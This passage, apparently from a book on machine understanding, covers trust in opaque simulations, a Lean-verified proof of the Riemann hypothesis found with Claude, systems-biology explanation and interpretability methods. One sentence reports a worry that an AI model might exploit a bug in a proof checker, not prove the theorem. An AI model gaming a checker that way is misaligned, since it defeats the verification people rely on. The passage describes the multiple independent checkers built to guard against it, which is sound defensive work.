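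The component alone wasn't enough to predict induction. The researchers also designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and blocked ten networks from acquiring induction. The component formed in all ten, so forecasts based on it were wrong every time. A rule that also took account of the rest of the mechanism gave no false alarms. For induction, at least, the timing had seemed unpredictable only because people didn't know what to measure. But these were small networks, and researchers already understood how induction works, so the method doesn't yet extend to the largest models.

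## Relying on results whose computation nobody can follow

If we can find out how a system will behave only by simulating it, we have to rely on the computer that runs the simulation. Philosophers of science were asking what justifies relying on it before large language models existed, mostly about simulations of things like the weather. Their answers help explain when we can trust the output of a process we can't follow. Whether a system with trustworthy outputs also understands anything is a separate question.

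A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and, at each short time step, calculates the temperature, pressure and wind in every cell from the values at the previous step. This only approximates the equations of physics, which treat air as continuous. *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), an encyclopedia entry revised in 2026, explains that modellers also replace processes too small for the grid, such as clouds smaller than a cell, with simpler mathematical descriptions whose numbers are not fully determined by physics or mathematics. The entry quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable".

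### Essential opacity

You can justify the result of a short calculation by checking each step. But if a supercomputer performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person checking one operation a second without stopping would need about 32 million years to check one second of its work.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process essentially opaque to humans if our nature makes it impossible for us to know every step that matters. Learning more may remove ordinary opacity but can't remove this kind. Dividing the work among many people doesn't help either, because the computations in most simulations are too fast and complex for any group to reproduce. Humphreys thinks this pushes humans away from the centre of science and leaves us with what he calls the *anthropocentric predicament*, in which we have to evaluate methods that exceed our own abilities.

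Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take "impossible" to mean impossible for someone with limited time, space and mental capacity. It isn't logically impossible for a person to check 10¹⁵ additions, since that involves no contradiction. Durán and Formanek also distinguish having access to the steps from being able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. A complete printout would give you access to the steps, but you still couldn't survey them.

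San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that even essential opacity comes in degrees. Scientists may make a process less opaque, but their own limitations stop them from making it completely transparent. This fits trained networks. If researchers worked out the algorithm a language model uses to add numbers, the model would become much less opaque, although nobody could check every multiplication it performs to produce a long answer.

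### Is this a new problem?

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They separate two questions about whether a simulation is reliable. The first, whether the computer's numbers are close enough to the true solution of the equations, is a question for mathematicians. The second, whether the equations describe the real system correctly, applies to every model, including those scientists can solve with pencil and paper.

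Frigg and Reiss give the example of a double pendulum, which has a second arm hinged to the first. No one knows a formula for its motion, so a computer has to calculate it step by step. But the symbols in its equations still stand for angles and positions, as they do for an ordinary pendulum. If a mathematician discovered a formula, they say, we wouldn't have to rethink how the model relates to the world.

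Humphreys replies that something important would change, because we could then follow the steps from the model to the prediction. He also says that before the 1940s, theoretical science could not automate those steps in a way that left people unable to inspect some of them. The two sides seem to be discussing different things. Frigg and Reiss are right that the equations would keep their meaning, and Humphreys is right that we would have a new reason to believe the prediction.

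Frigg and Reiss concede one difficulty that matters for neural networks. When a simulation matches the observations, a mistake in the equations may have cancelled out a mistake in the calculation. The match then gives little reason to expect success elsewhere, since the two mistakes may not cancel under new conditions. Scientists who can check the equations and the calculation separately have better grounds for using the simulation where they have no data.

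### Four grounds for trusting a simulation

Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are essentially opaque but argue that it can still be reasonable to believe their results. They start from *process reliabilism*, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made your good cup of coffee, your next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made the first one by luck.

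Their version, *computational reliabilism*, applies this to simulations:

If S believes p because of the results of a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified.

A researcher doesn't have to check the simulation's steps. But Durán and Formanek say that one who relies on a test of the simulation should be able to give reasons for thinking the test is reliable, which Goldman's theory doesn't require. They describe four grounds for calling a simulation reliable, and weather and climate models can illustrate each one.

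The strongest basis for relying on such results is *verification and validation*. Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations accurately. Programmers might run a weather model on a simple airflow whose exact solution they already know. Validation checks the model against the world, for example by comparing last month's forecasts with the recorded temperatures.

*Robustness analysis* looks for a result that several different models share. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions and tracked travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the regional one, 5 to 10% more of the population was infected, because it left out most of the detail about who meets whom. The timing was therefore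 a more robust result than the size. Climate scientists can check whether models that represent clouds and oceans differently all predict warming when carbon dioxide rises. Running one model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions isn't enough, because every run would share the model's structural mistakes.

A *history of successes and failures* can support trust in a new simulation that reuses old techniques. If a way of approximating clouds has worked in many earlier weather models, modellers have some reason to trust it in the next one. But Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field may fail in another. A cloud approximation that works in today's climate might fail in a much warmer one.

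*Expert knowledge* is usually the weakest ground on its own, because individual experts can be idiosyncratic. Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge which results are plausible. For example, a climatologist whose model showed permanent snow across the Sahara would look for a bug. Durán and Formanek think expertise matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. Nobody can yet compare a projection for 2100 with that year's temperatures. They add that this does not excuse weaker standards of validation.

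This seems a good account of why we can trust a weather forecast without following the computation. Durán and Formanek admit that it leaves one gap, since each test of reliability may depend on another process that also has to be reliable, and they can't say where the chain ends. But the same gap exists when people check a calculation by hand, because they rely on their memory and eyesight.

### What changes with deep learning

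Neural networks can now forecast the weather too. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart describes networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, across the globe. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, but the combined forecasts of 32 networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks did better than conventional models.

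Two of the grounds for trust are weaker for these networks. Verification compares a program with the equations it is meant to solve, but these networks weren't meant to solve any particular equations of the atmosphere. Experts also can't review the assumptions in the weights, since nobody chose them. Researchers can still compare forecasts with the weather, train different kinds of network and record the networks' failures. These checks can be enough to justify relying on a forecast, at least in conditions like those in which they tested the network.

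Scientists usually want to understand the weather as well as predict it. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, not the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her example of a model that anyone can follow is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of counter occupy a grid. If more than 70% of a counter's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. By the time the counters stop moving, the board is segregated, even though each counter stays put if just 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. Schelling's model showed how such preferences *could* segregate a city. But although the model was completely transparent, it couldn't explain why any real city was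 segregated until researchers had evidence about why people actually move, and they didn't get any until years later.

Sullivan also points out that some ignorance about a program is harmless. To calculate 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), one program can keep a running product, while another can multiply 7 by 6!, having found 6! from 5! in the same way. Both get 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it used.

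She is right that transparency isn't enough and that we can often ignore details. But we know the main rule of Schelling's model and are missing only the details of how a computer carries it out, whereas we may not know the main rule of a trained network.

Beisbart asks whether scientists who learn from a network that a storm will occur also understand *why* it will occur. To understand this, they would need a largely correct explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for instance about what would happen in slightly different conditions. So the network would have to contain an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. Even if it does, they can't accept or use an explanation they haven't identified.

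Beisbart agrees that a network can help in a longer investigation. Meteorologists might change the soil moisture in the input, notice that the predicted storm disappears, and then use other evidence to test whether dry soil really prevents such storms. Their understanding would then come from the whole investigation. Beisbart's answer seems right for someone who has only the forecast, and Sullivan's point explains why the meteorologists would need the other evidence.

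Both philosophers discuss what a network helps *people* understand. How much scientists learn from a network's forecasts about why storms form does not show whether the network itself understands storms.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, where scientists show that it is correct. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream and then confirm it in the laboratory, and others can accept the result without a theory of dreams. Duede argues that opaque networks can similarly lead to justified breakthroughs, and that we can see this if we look at their role in the whole research process.

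The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an unusually clear example. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to other values of s. According to the hypothesis, apart from the negative even numbers, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½. This gives the best possible control over how the prime numbers are spread out.

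On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and he wrote no conventional paper. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

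It was a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they use computers. Computers had already checked formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof.

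Acceptance by the kernel isn't the only thing to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that Lean code written by AI needs further tests. The code might prove a different statement from the one in its title, for example. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with this within a day:

1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
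2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people use several checkers because a bug in one probably won't be in the others. AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had therefore written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

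These are much the same grounds for trust as Durán and Formanek's. The formal proof about Breitner's checker is a kind of verification, the agreement among checkers is a kind of robustness, and experts vetted the statement. But these are grounds for trusting the checkers, and the justification doesn't depend on Claude's reliability. The proof would be just as good if Claude had been wrong in every earlier conversation, or if somebody had produced the same 17 million lines by accident. By contrast, our reason for believing a network's weather forecast depends on how reliable that network is.

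People could believe the theorem without anyone explaining how Claude found the proof, or even understanding the proof itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors on 21 November. His guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models, was still a working draft the next day, with 265 pages and an argument that relied on 13 statements the guide didn't yet prove. A few days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. The shorter proof should be easier to study, but people didn't need it to believe the theorem either.

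### From reliable answers to understanding

Being able to trust a system's answers about a subject doesn't show that the system understands it. A pocket calculator multiplies more reliably than any mathematician, yet hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Understanding doesn't guarantee reliable answers either, since a mathematician who understands multiplication may still forget to carry a digit.

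A basic calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, but it can't explain why the product of two odd numbers is always odd, or determine whether to multiply or divide to split a restaurant bill. Its user has to do that. So getting new *instances* of a problem right isn't enough for understanding. By the working definition, the calculator has hardly any understanding of numbers, because it can't adapt when the kind of problem changes.

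Reliability is better evidence of understanding when the problems are of new and varied kinds. Suppose a system either understands a subject or relies on a collection of tricks, each of which works for one kind of problem. The chance that it can solve any given kind is 0.9 if it understands and 0.5 if it relies on tricks. Suppose also that it gets either all or none of the problems of one kind right, and that your initial credence that it understands is 0.1.

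| What the system solves | Likelihood ratio | New credence that it understands |
|---|---|---|
| Ten problems of one kind | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.17 |
| One problem of each of ten kinds | 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 | 0.98 |

The ten scores are the same in both rows, but one trick can explain all the successes in the first row, while explaining those in the second would take ten. The figure of 357 is too high for real systems, because it assumes that a system with one trick is no more likely to have another. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may have tricks for many kinds of problem.

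Success in varied conditions also makes it less likely that a system does well only because its mistakes cancel out, a possibility that worries Frigg and Reiss. A system with two compensating errors can do very well in familiar conditions, but it will probably fail when conditions change enough to affect one error and not the other. Another useful test is whether the system can reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. Someone who understands storms should be able to predict how a warmer sea would affect one and suggest what could have made it form further north. A network that only produces forecasts might manage the first task if a researcher changed its input, but it has no direct way to do the second.

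Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published one. A system that uses Lean can discard steps that the kernel rejects, so some of its success may come from trial and error. But the kernel only checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful, and there are far too many valid steps to try them all. Finding the proof is therefore much better evidence of mathematical understanding than a calculator's perfect record. Alpöge also worked on the proof, so it isn't evidence about Claude alone.

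Even a very hard proof is also evidence from only one problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That struggle would be evidence against a general understanding of the world, but not against an understanding of number theory. To test whether Claude understands the number theory, mathematicians could ask it which parts of the proof would still work for a slightly different function and where the argument would fail.

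People who think that understanding requires the right internal process, like the imaginary Dr Decode, can also count varied success as evidence of understanding, because fewer kinds of process could produce it. But they would still want to know how Claude found the proof, and the 17 million lines of Lean don't record that.

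## Using partial explanations, as systems biologists do

Explaining how Claude found its proof would mean explaining a very large network, and we may never explain it completely. Similarly, nobody can explain everything that happens in a living cell, but systems biologists can explain quite a lot about how cells keep time, divide and die. Their work gives some idea of what we can and can't learn from a partial explanation.

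Systems biologists study networks of genes, proteins and chemical reactions, usually by building mathematical models of them. In *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, Brigandt, Green and O'Malley trace the field's present form to the late 1990s, when biologists learned to sequence DNA quickly and measure the interactions between molecules automatically. These methods produced far more data about a cell's parts than anyone could interpret unaided.

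A list of parts doesn't explain a cell because the effect of one molecule depends on what is happening elsewhere in the network. If a drug blocks a protein, a feedback loop may make the cell produce more of it, or another protein may do the same job. *Modeling complexity* (MacLeod and Nersessian, 2018) gives this interdependence as part of the reason cancer and cystic fibrosis are so hard to treat. A complete list of a language model's weights likewise doesn't explain the model.

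### How a cell keeps time

A mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts, their operations and their organisation produce its behaviour. In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that after researchers take a system apart, they also have to put it back together, at least on paper, to check that those parts would produce the behaviour. Researchers can do this in their heads if the parts act one after another. If the parts affect one another in loops, researchers need a mathematical model whose variables and terms stand for the parts and operations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the result a *dynamic mechanistic explanation*.

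Their main example is the circadian clock, which keeps many processes in living things on a cycle of about 24 hours even without cues to the time of day. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported mutant fruit flies whose daily cycle was too short, too long or missing. Konopka traced all three mutations to the same place on one chromosome and named the gene there *period*, or *per*.

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into a molecule called messenger RNA. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the amount of messenger RNA from *per* rises and falls every day, and that the amount of the protein, PER, follows about eight hours later. They proposed a feedback loop:

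1. The cell copies *per* into messenger RNA and uses the copies to make PER.
2. PER moves into the nucleus, where the genes are.
3. As PER builds up in the nucleus, it stops the cell from copying *per*.
4. The PER in the nucleus gradually breaks down, and the cell is no longer making enough to replace it.
5. When little PER is left, the cell starts copying *per* again.

You can trace this loop in your head and see how it might keep oscillating forever. But you can't tell whether it would, because in many systems the oscillations shrink until the system settles at a steady level.

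Albert Goldbeter investigated this in 1995 with a model of five equations. One of them gives the rate at which the amount of messenger RNA outside the nucleus, M, changes:

dM/dt = a × Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + Pⁿ) − b × M/(L + M)

Here P is the amount of PER in the nucleus, and n is the number of PER molecules that must act together to block the gene. The constants a and b are the fastest rates at which messenger RNA can accumulate and break down. K is the amount of PER that halves production, and L is the amount of messenger RNA at which breakdown runs at half its top speed. With no PER in the nucleus, the cell makes messenger RNA at the full rate a. The rate falls to a/2 when P rises to K, and to a/82 when P rises to three times K and n is 4.

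Goldbeter's model soon settled into a steady state for some values of the constants. For others, which he argued were biologically plausible, the amounts of messenger RNA and PER kept rising and falling on a 24-hour cycle. He could vary the length of the cycle from 19.3 to 64 hours by changing only how fast PER breaks down before it enters the nucleus. This suggested a reason why some of Konopka's flies had fast clocks and others had slow ones.

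Even people who use models can get this kind of question wrong. In 1965 Brian Goodwin simulated a similar loop and concluded that it would keep oscillating if just two or three molecules had to act together to block the gene. Three years later J. S. Griffith found that more than nine were needed, which biologists considered unrealistic.

The 1990 explanation was wrong in one respect. PER can't attach to DNA, so it can't block its own gene directly. Over the next decade or so, biologists found other molecules that complete the loop. In mammals, PER joins another protein, and together they disable a second pair of proteins that would otherwise switch the gene on. But the feedback loop is still central to the explanation. So researchers can be right about how a mechanism is organised before they know all its parts. They also didn't have to explain the rest of the cell to explain how it keeps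 time.

Understanding one cell still doesn't explain how an animal keeps time. In 1995 David Welsh and colleagues separated neurons from the part of the brain that controls daily rhythms in mammals, and found that the neurons' cycles ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although whole animals are very regular. Didier Gonze and colleagues later modelled 1,000 such cells, each of which released a chemical that affected the others. When they set the strength of this effect to zero, the cells kept different times, but at 0.5 the cells synchronised.

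### Why a dying cell can't change course

Running a model step by step doesn't always answer the question we're asking. Brigandt's *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation* gives the example of programmed cell death, in which a damaged cell destroys itself. Once this process starts, it should not stop halfway, so biologists want to know why it continues even if the signal that triggered it goes away.

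The destruction begins when the cell has a lot of the enzyme caspase-3 in its active form. Thomas Eissing and colleagues ran several simulations with different starting signals. If the signal was strong enough, active caspase-3 rose and stayed high. Brigandt argues that the simulations show what happens but don't explain why the change is irreversible.

The cell's state is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for low caspase-3 activity and one for high, separated by a hill. After a small disturbance, the ball rolls back to the bottom of its valley. As the signal gets stronger, the low-activity valley gets shallower, until at a certain threshold it disappears and the ball rolls into the high-activity one. When the signal weakens, the low-activity valley returns, but the hill keeps the ball in the high-activity one.

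The cell can recover only if the high valley also disappears when the signal is weak enough. Stefan Legewie and colleagues found that in their model of the real mechanism, the high valley remains even when the signal falls to zero. When they removed one feedback link from the model, the valley disappeared before the signal reached zero, so the cell could recover. Yeast cells use a reversible arrangement like this to move between phases of cell division, because they have to return to the beginning of the cycle.

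Brigandt's point also applies to language models. Suppose a chatbot has accepted a user's false assumption in each of a thousand test conversations. You would have good evidence that it will do so again, but you might not know which inputs, if any, would make it reject the assumption. You would want to know this to judge whether the chatbot understands, because the working definition of understanding concerns what a system can do when the case changes.

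### Design motifs and the shape of a network

*Network motifs* are patterns of connection that recur in many biological networks. One is the feedforward loop, in which X acts on Z both directly and through Y. Suppose Z needs both signals to activate, and Y takes five minutes to respond to X. If X is active for only three minutes, Y never responds and Z stays inactive. If X stays active for twenty minutes, Z activates after about five. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. Brigandt and colleagues suggest that this would help a cell avoid making an enzyme that takes a lot of resources to make when the substance it is for is available only briefly.

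The explanation doesn't specify what X, Y and Z are made of. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that it is still mechanistic, because it identifies the organisation that produces the behaviour. They think leaving out details of the parts is often the right way to explain what a pattern of connections does.

A motif that recurs in many networks need not have the same function in all of them. Brigandt and colleagues report that many biologists think feedforward loops are common because natural selection favoured what they do, while some simulations suggest the loops could be a by-product of how genomes gain and lose genes. Biologists also disagree about whether a motif works the same way inside a large network as on its own.

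Other explanations rely on the shape of the whole network. Philippe Huneman calls them *topological explanations*, and they leave out even the timing of the interactions. In a *scale-free* network, for example, the share of nodes with k connections is roughly proportional to 1/kᵞ, for some constant γ. If γ is 2, nodes with ten connections are a hundred times rarer than nodes with one. Random damage therefore usually affects nodes with few connections, and the network keeps working. Damage to one of the few highly connected nodes, or hubs, can be disastrous. HIV attacks a similar weak point in the human immune system, the CD4+ T cells, which are at the centre of a network of signals.

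Huneman doesn't consider these explanations mechanistic, because they don't list the activities of the parts or follow them in order. But Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, argues that the regulatory networks inside single-celled organisms don't require an alternative form of explanation. To judge what a system can do, it is more useful to ask which questions an explanation answers than whether it is mechanistic. The shape of the immune network helps explain why losing CD4+ T cells is so harmful, but a biologist who knew only the shape wouldn't know what those cells do.

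Biologists can sometimes infer a system's organisation from its behaviour. When the bacterium *E. coli* meets a repellent chemical, it changes how often it tumbles, but the system that detects the chemical soon returns to its original level of activity, ready to respond if the concentration changes again. Engineers achieve the same effect using *integral feedback*, in which a system adds up its errors over time and uses the total to correct itself. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues proved in 2000 that, at least for linear systems, anything that returns exactly to its original level in this way must use integral feedback.

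If someone proved that a language model could have a certain ability only if it were organised in a certain way, we could infer that organisation by testing for the ability. But the ability would have to be much more demanding than giving a few correct answers, because networks A and B give the same answers in all four training cases and still follow different procedures.

### Predicting and controlling without an accurate mechanism

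Systems biologists often want an accurate mechanism but can't get one. MacLeod and Nersessian spent five years studying two laboratories where most of the modellers had trained as engineers. One laboratory only built models, while the other also did experiments. The modellers rarely had all the measurements their equations required. They had to combine results that others had obtained under different conditions, and often couldn't persuade experimentalists to do a missing experiment when they needed it.

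One modeller was trying to improve a model of how the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* breaks down sugar. She eventually hoped to engineer the bacterium to make a drug and survive stomach acid, so it could deliver the drug to the intestine. The existing model correctly produced a peak in one chemical at the initial glucose level, but missed the peak when she set it to 20, 40 or 80 millimoles. She had data for only some of the parameters, so she changed the others and watched how the model responded.

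In a 2015 paper, MacLeod and Nersessian argued that modellers in these laboratories gave up an accurate account of the mechanism so that they could predict and control a few chosen variables. Brigandt and colleagues retell one of their examples, a model of how plants make lignin, which hardens cell walls. Biofuel producers want plants with less lignin. Because the model relied on estimated parameters, it didn't necessarily explain how plants make lignin. But it did identify a robust relation between certain components and the amount of lignin, which indicated what to change.

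A model can be useful for control while misrepresenting the mechanism. Suppose a plant turns a raw material into lignin in two steps, and 100 units of raw material produce 30 units of lignin. In one model, the first step converts 50% of the raw material and the second converts 60% of what it receives. In another, the first step converts 60% and the second 50%. Both models correctly predict that halving the raw material will halve the lignin. But if a new enzyme makes the second step convert everything it receives, the first model predicts 50 units of lignin and the second predicts 60.

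Someone who has tested either model only by varying the raw material can reasonably use that model to choose how much raw material to supply, but they can't yet say which step wastes more or predict the effect of changing a step.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The modellers knew that they didn't have an accurate mechanism. Thinking you have found one when you haven't is more dangerous. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested some common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood.

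Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are wired together. This let the pair simulate the chip, record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as different kinds of behaviour, and simulated ten seconds of each game starting up.

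Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, they knew what a good explanation of their subject would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. This may cause an arithmetic circuit to add the numbers in two small stores, called registers, and save the result. The arithmetic circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

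| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 belong to circuits that do simple, general jobs, such as addition, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. If only one of three games happens to need a certain circuit to start up, breaking that circuit will stop only that game, but a fourth game might need it too.

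The other methods gave results that looked just as promising:

| Method | Result | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors had a strong relation to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness; the relation probably came from different stages of the game |
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
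| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether past activity in one region helped predict activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall and suggested a link between two independent parts of the decoder |
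| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals | Some signals matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording also looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, but treating the transistors as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch on at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn something from it about how the neurons interact, but in the chip it came from very simple interactions.

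Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* says that Jonas and Kording "had discovered almost nothing". That is slightly unfair, since the clock and the registers' influence on the accumulator were real findings. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording could separate the real findings from the misleading ones only because they already knew how the chip worked.

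### What neuroscientists can say in reply

The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News, some people at a workshop where Jonas presented it said they had had the same idea ten years earlier but never got round to it. *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover, according to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). The post also mocks the premise that the brain works like a supercomputer. If that premise is wrong, methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain.

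Jonas and Kording accept that we should be sceptical about generalising from the chip to the brain. Brains work in parallel far more, for instance, and their regions may be more specialised, so a neuron that responds to brightness may be more informative than a transistor that does. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no randomness, and the researchers could measure or change anything they liked. The methods' failure on the chip therefore gives neuroscientists a good reason to check them, though it doesn't show how often they mislead neuroscientists about brains.

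A neuroscientist could also object that the experiments were badly designed. Starting a video game involves many computations at once, and a good experimenter would try to isolate one. Jonas and Kording largely agree. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, breaking transistors might have revealed much more about what each one did. Researchers who suspected that the chip contained adders could also have searched for them. But it is extremely difficult to make an animal do something that uses only one kind of computation.

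*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result "sobering" and questions whether examining the brain's hardware is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour. Jonas and Kording are less pessimistic about examining the hardware. They needed the chip's wiring diagram to simulate it, and they think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but only with different approaches.

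### Steering and explaining language models

Interpretability researchers could easily make similar mistakes. A unit that is active whenever a language model answers chemistry questions may be like the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness. If disabling a unit stops the model from answering chemistry questions but not history questions, the unit may be like a Donkey Kong transistor, doing some general job that the model didn't need for the history questions in the test.

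Engineers may also be able to control a model without knowing how it is organised, just as you can learn to steer a car without knowing whether it has an electric motor or a petrol engine. Suppose they find that adding a certain list of numbers to a model's activations makes its answers more polite. They can expect the same change to work in similar conversations, and that may be all they need to build a product. But they don't yet know whether the change affects something the model uses to judge politeness or just makes words like "please" more likely. The Eiffel Tower experiments also showed that a successful change may not reveal how a model works, since altering other parts of the model was roughly as effective at changing where it placed the tower.

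This matters for anyone who thinks, as Block and the imaginary Dr Decode do, that understanding requires the right inner organisation. Suppose engineers can make a model discuss chemistry by increasing certain activations. If they would be about as likely to succeed whether the model relied on memorised sentences or on a general account of how atoms bond, their success shouldn't change anyone's credence that the model understands chemistry.

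An intervention can be strong evidence of how a system is organised when rival explanations predict different results. For example, researchers can alter a network's apparent record of a board position and check whether its moves suit the altered board. Similarly, changing the second step, unlike varying the raw material, can show which of the two lignin models is right.

Researchers can get evidence about a model's cognition by explaining only part of the model. Biologists explained how a fly's cells keep time without explaining how its wings grow. If researchers found out how a model balances chemical equations, they would have evidence about whether it understands that task, even if they didn't know how it writes sonnets. They couldn't assume that it understands the rest of chemistry, though, because it might use a general method for equations and memorised sentences for everything else.

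### Are circuits in neural networks like biological motifs?

Small circuits also recur in language models. In induction, for example, one component attends to the previous token, and another uses this information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. As with the feedforward loop, the explanation depends on how the components connect, and it holds whether the tokens are chemical symbols or French verbs.

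Researchers should be as cautious about inferring a recurring circuit's function as biologists are about motifs. The forecasting experiments on small networks showed that the component that attends to the previous token can also form in networks that never acquire induction, if it is useful for something else.

The analogy with cells is weaker for experiments, because networks are mostly easier to experiment on. Biologists can measure only some of what happens in a cell, and they can't return it to exactly its earlier state and try again. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, change a single number and then restore it. They can also train dozens of networks that differ only in their starting weights, to see whether the same circuit forms in each.

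These advantages aren't enough by themselves, because Jonas and Kording had complete measurements and exact repetition too. But interpretability researchers can also choose inputs that mainly test one ability, as a better study of the chip would have done. Copying a string of random letters, for example, tests far fewer abilities at once than running the opening of Donkey Kong.

The parts of a trained network are harder to identify than those of a cell or chip. Biologists can isolate a protein, and engineers can point to the area of a chip that contains an adder. In a trained network, many units may together represent one concept, and each may also help represent others. Researchers therefore have to work out what to count as a part before they can study how the parts fit together, and a poor choice could make a simple mechanism look complicated.

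Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems we already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this by building networks that carry out a known algorithm and asking colleagues who haven't seen the design to identify the algorithm. Networks A and B would be an easy first test. If a method couldn't tell them apart, we would have little reason to trust its findings about a chatbot. A method that passed might still fail on a network with billions of weights.

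## Looking inside for a representation of the world

Board games are useful for testing methods of looking inside networks because researchers can work out where every piece is from the list of moves, so they know what to look for. A network that sees only such lists and learns to continue them might keep track of the pieces, or it might rely only on patterns in the lists. If it keeps a record of the board, updates it after each move and uses it to choose the next move, it has a *world model*, though one limited to the game.

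The answer matters most to people like the imaginary Dr Decode, who think that understanding depends on what happens inside. Millière and Buckner describe an account of representation on which a network represents the board only if its activations carry information about the board and the network uses that information. Researchers test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions.

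### How probes work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact off a network's activations. To find out whether a network records the state of a certain square, they would:

1. Run the network on many games and save its activations at one layer after each move, along with the true state of the square.
2. Train the probe to predict the state from the activations alone, leaving the network's own weights as they are.
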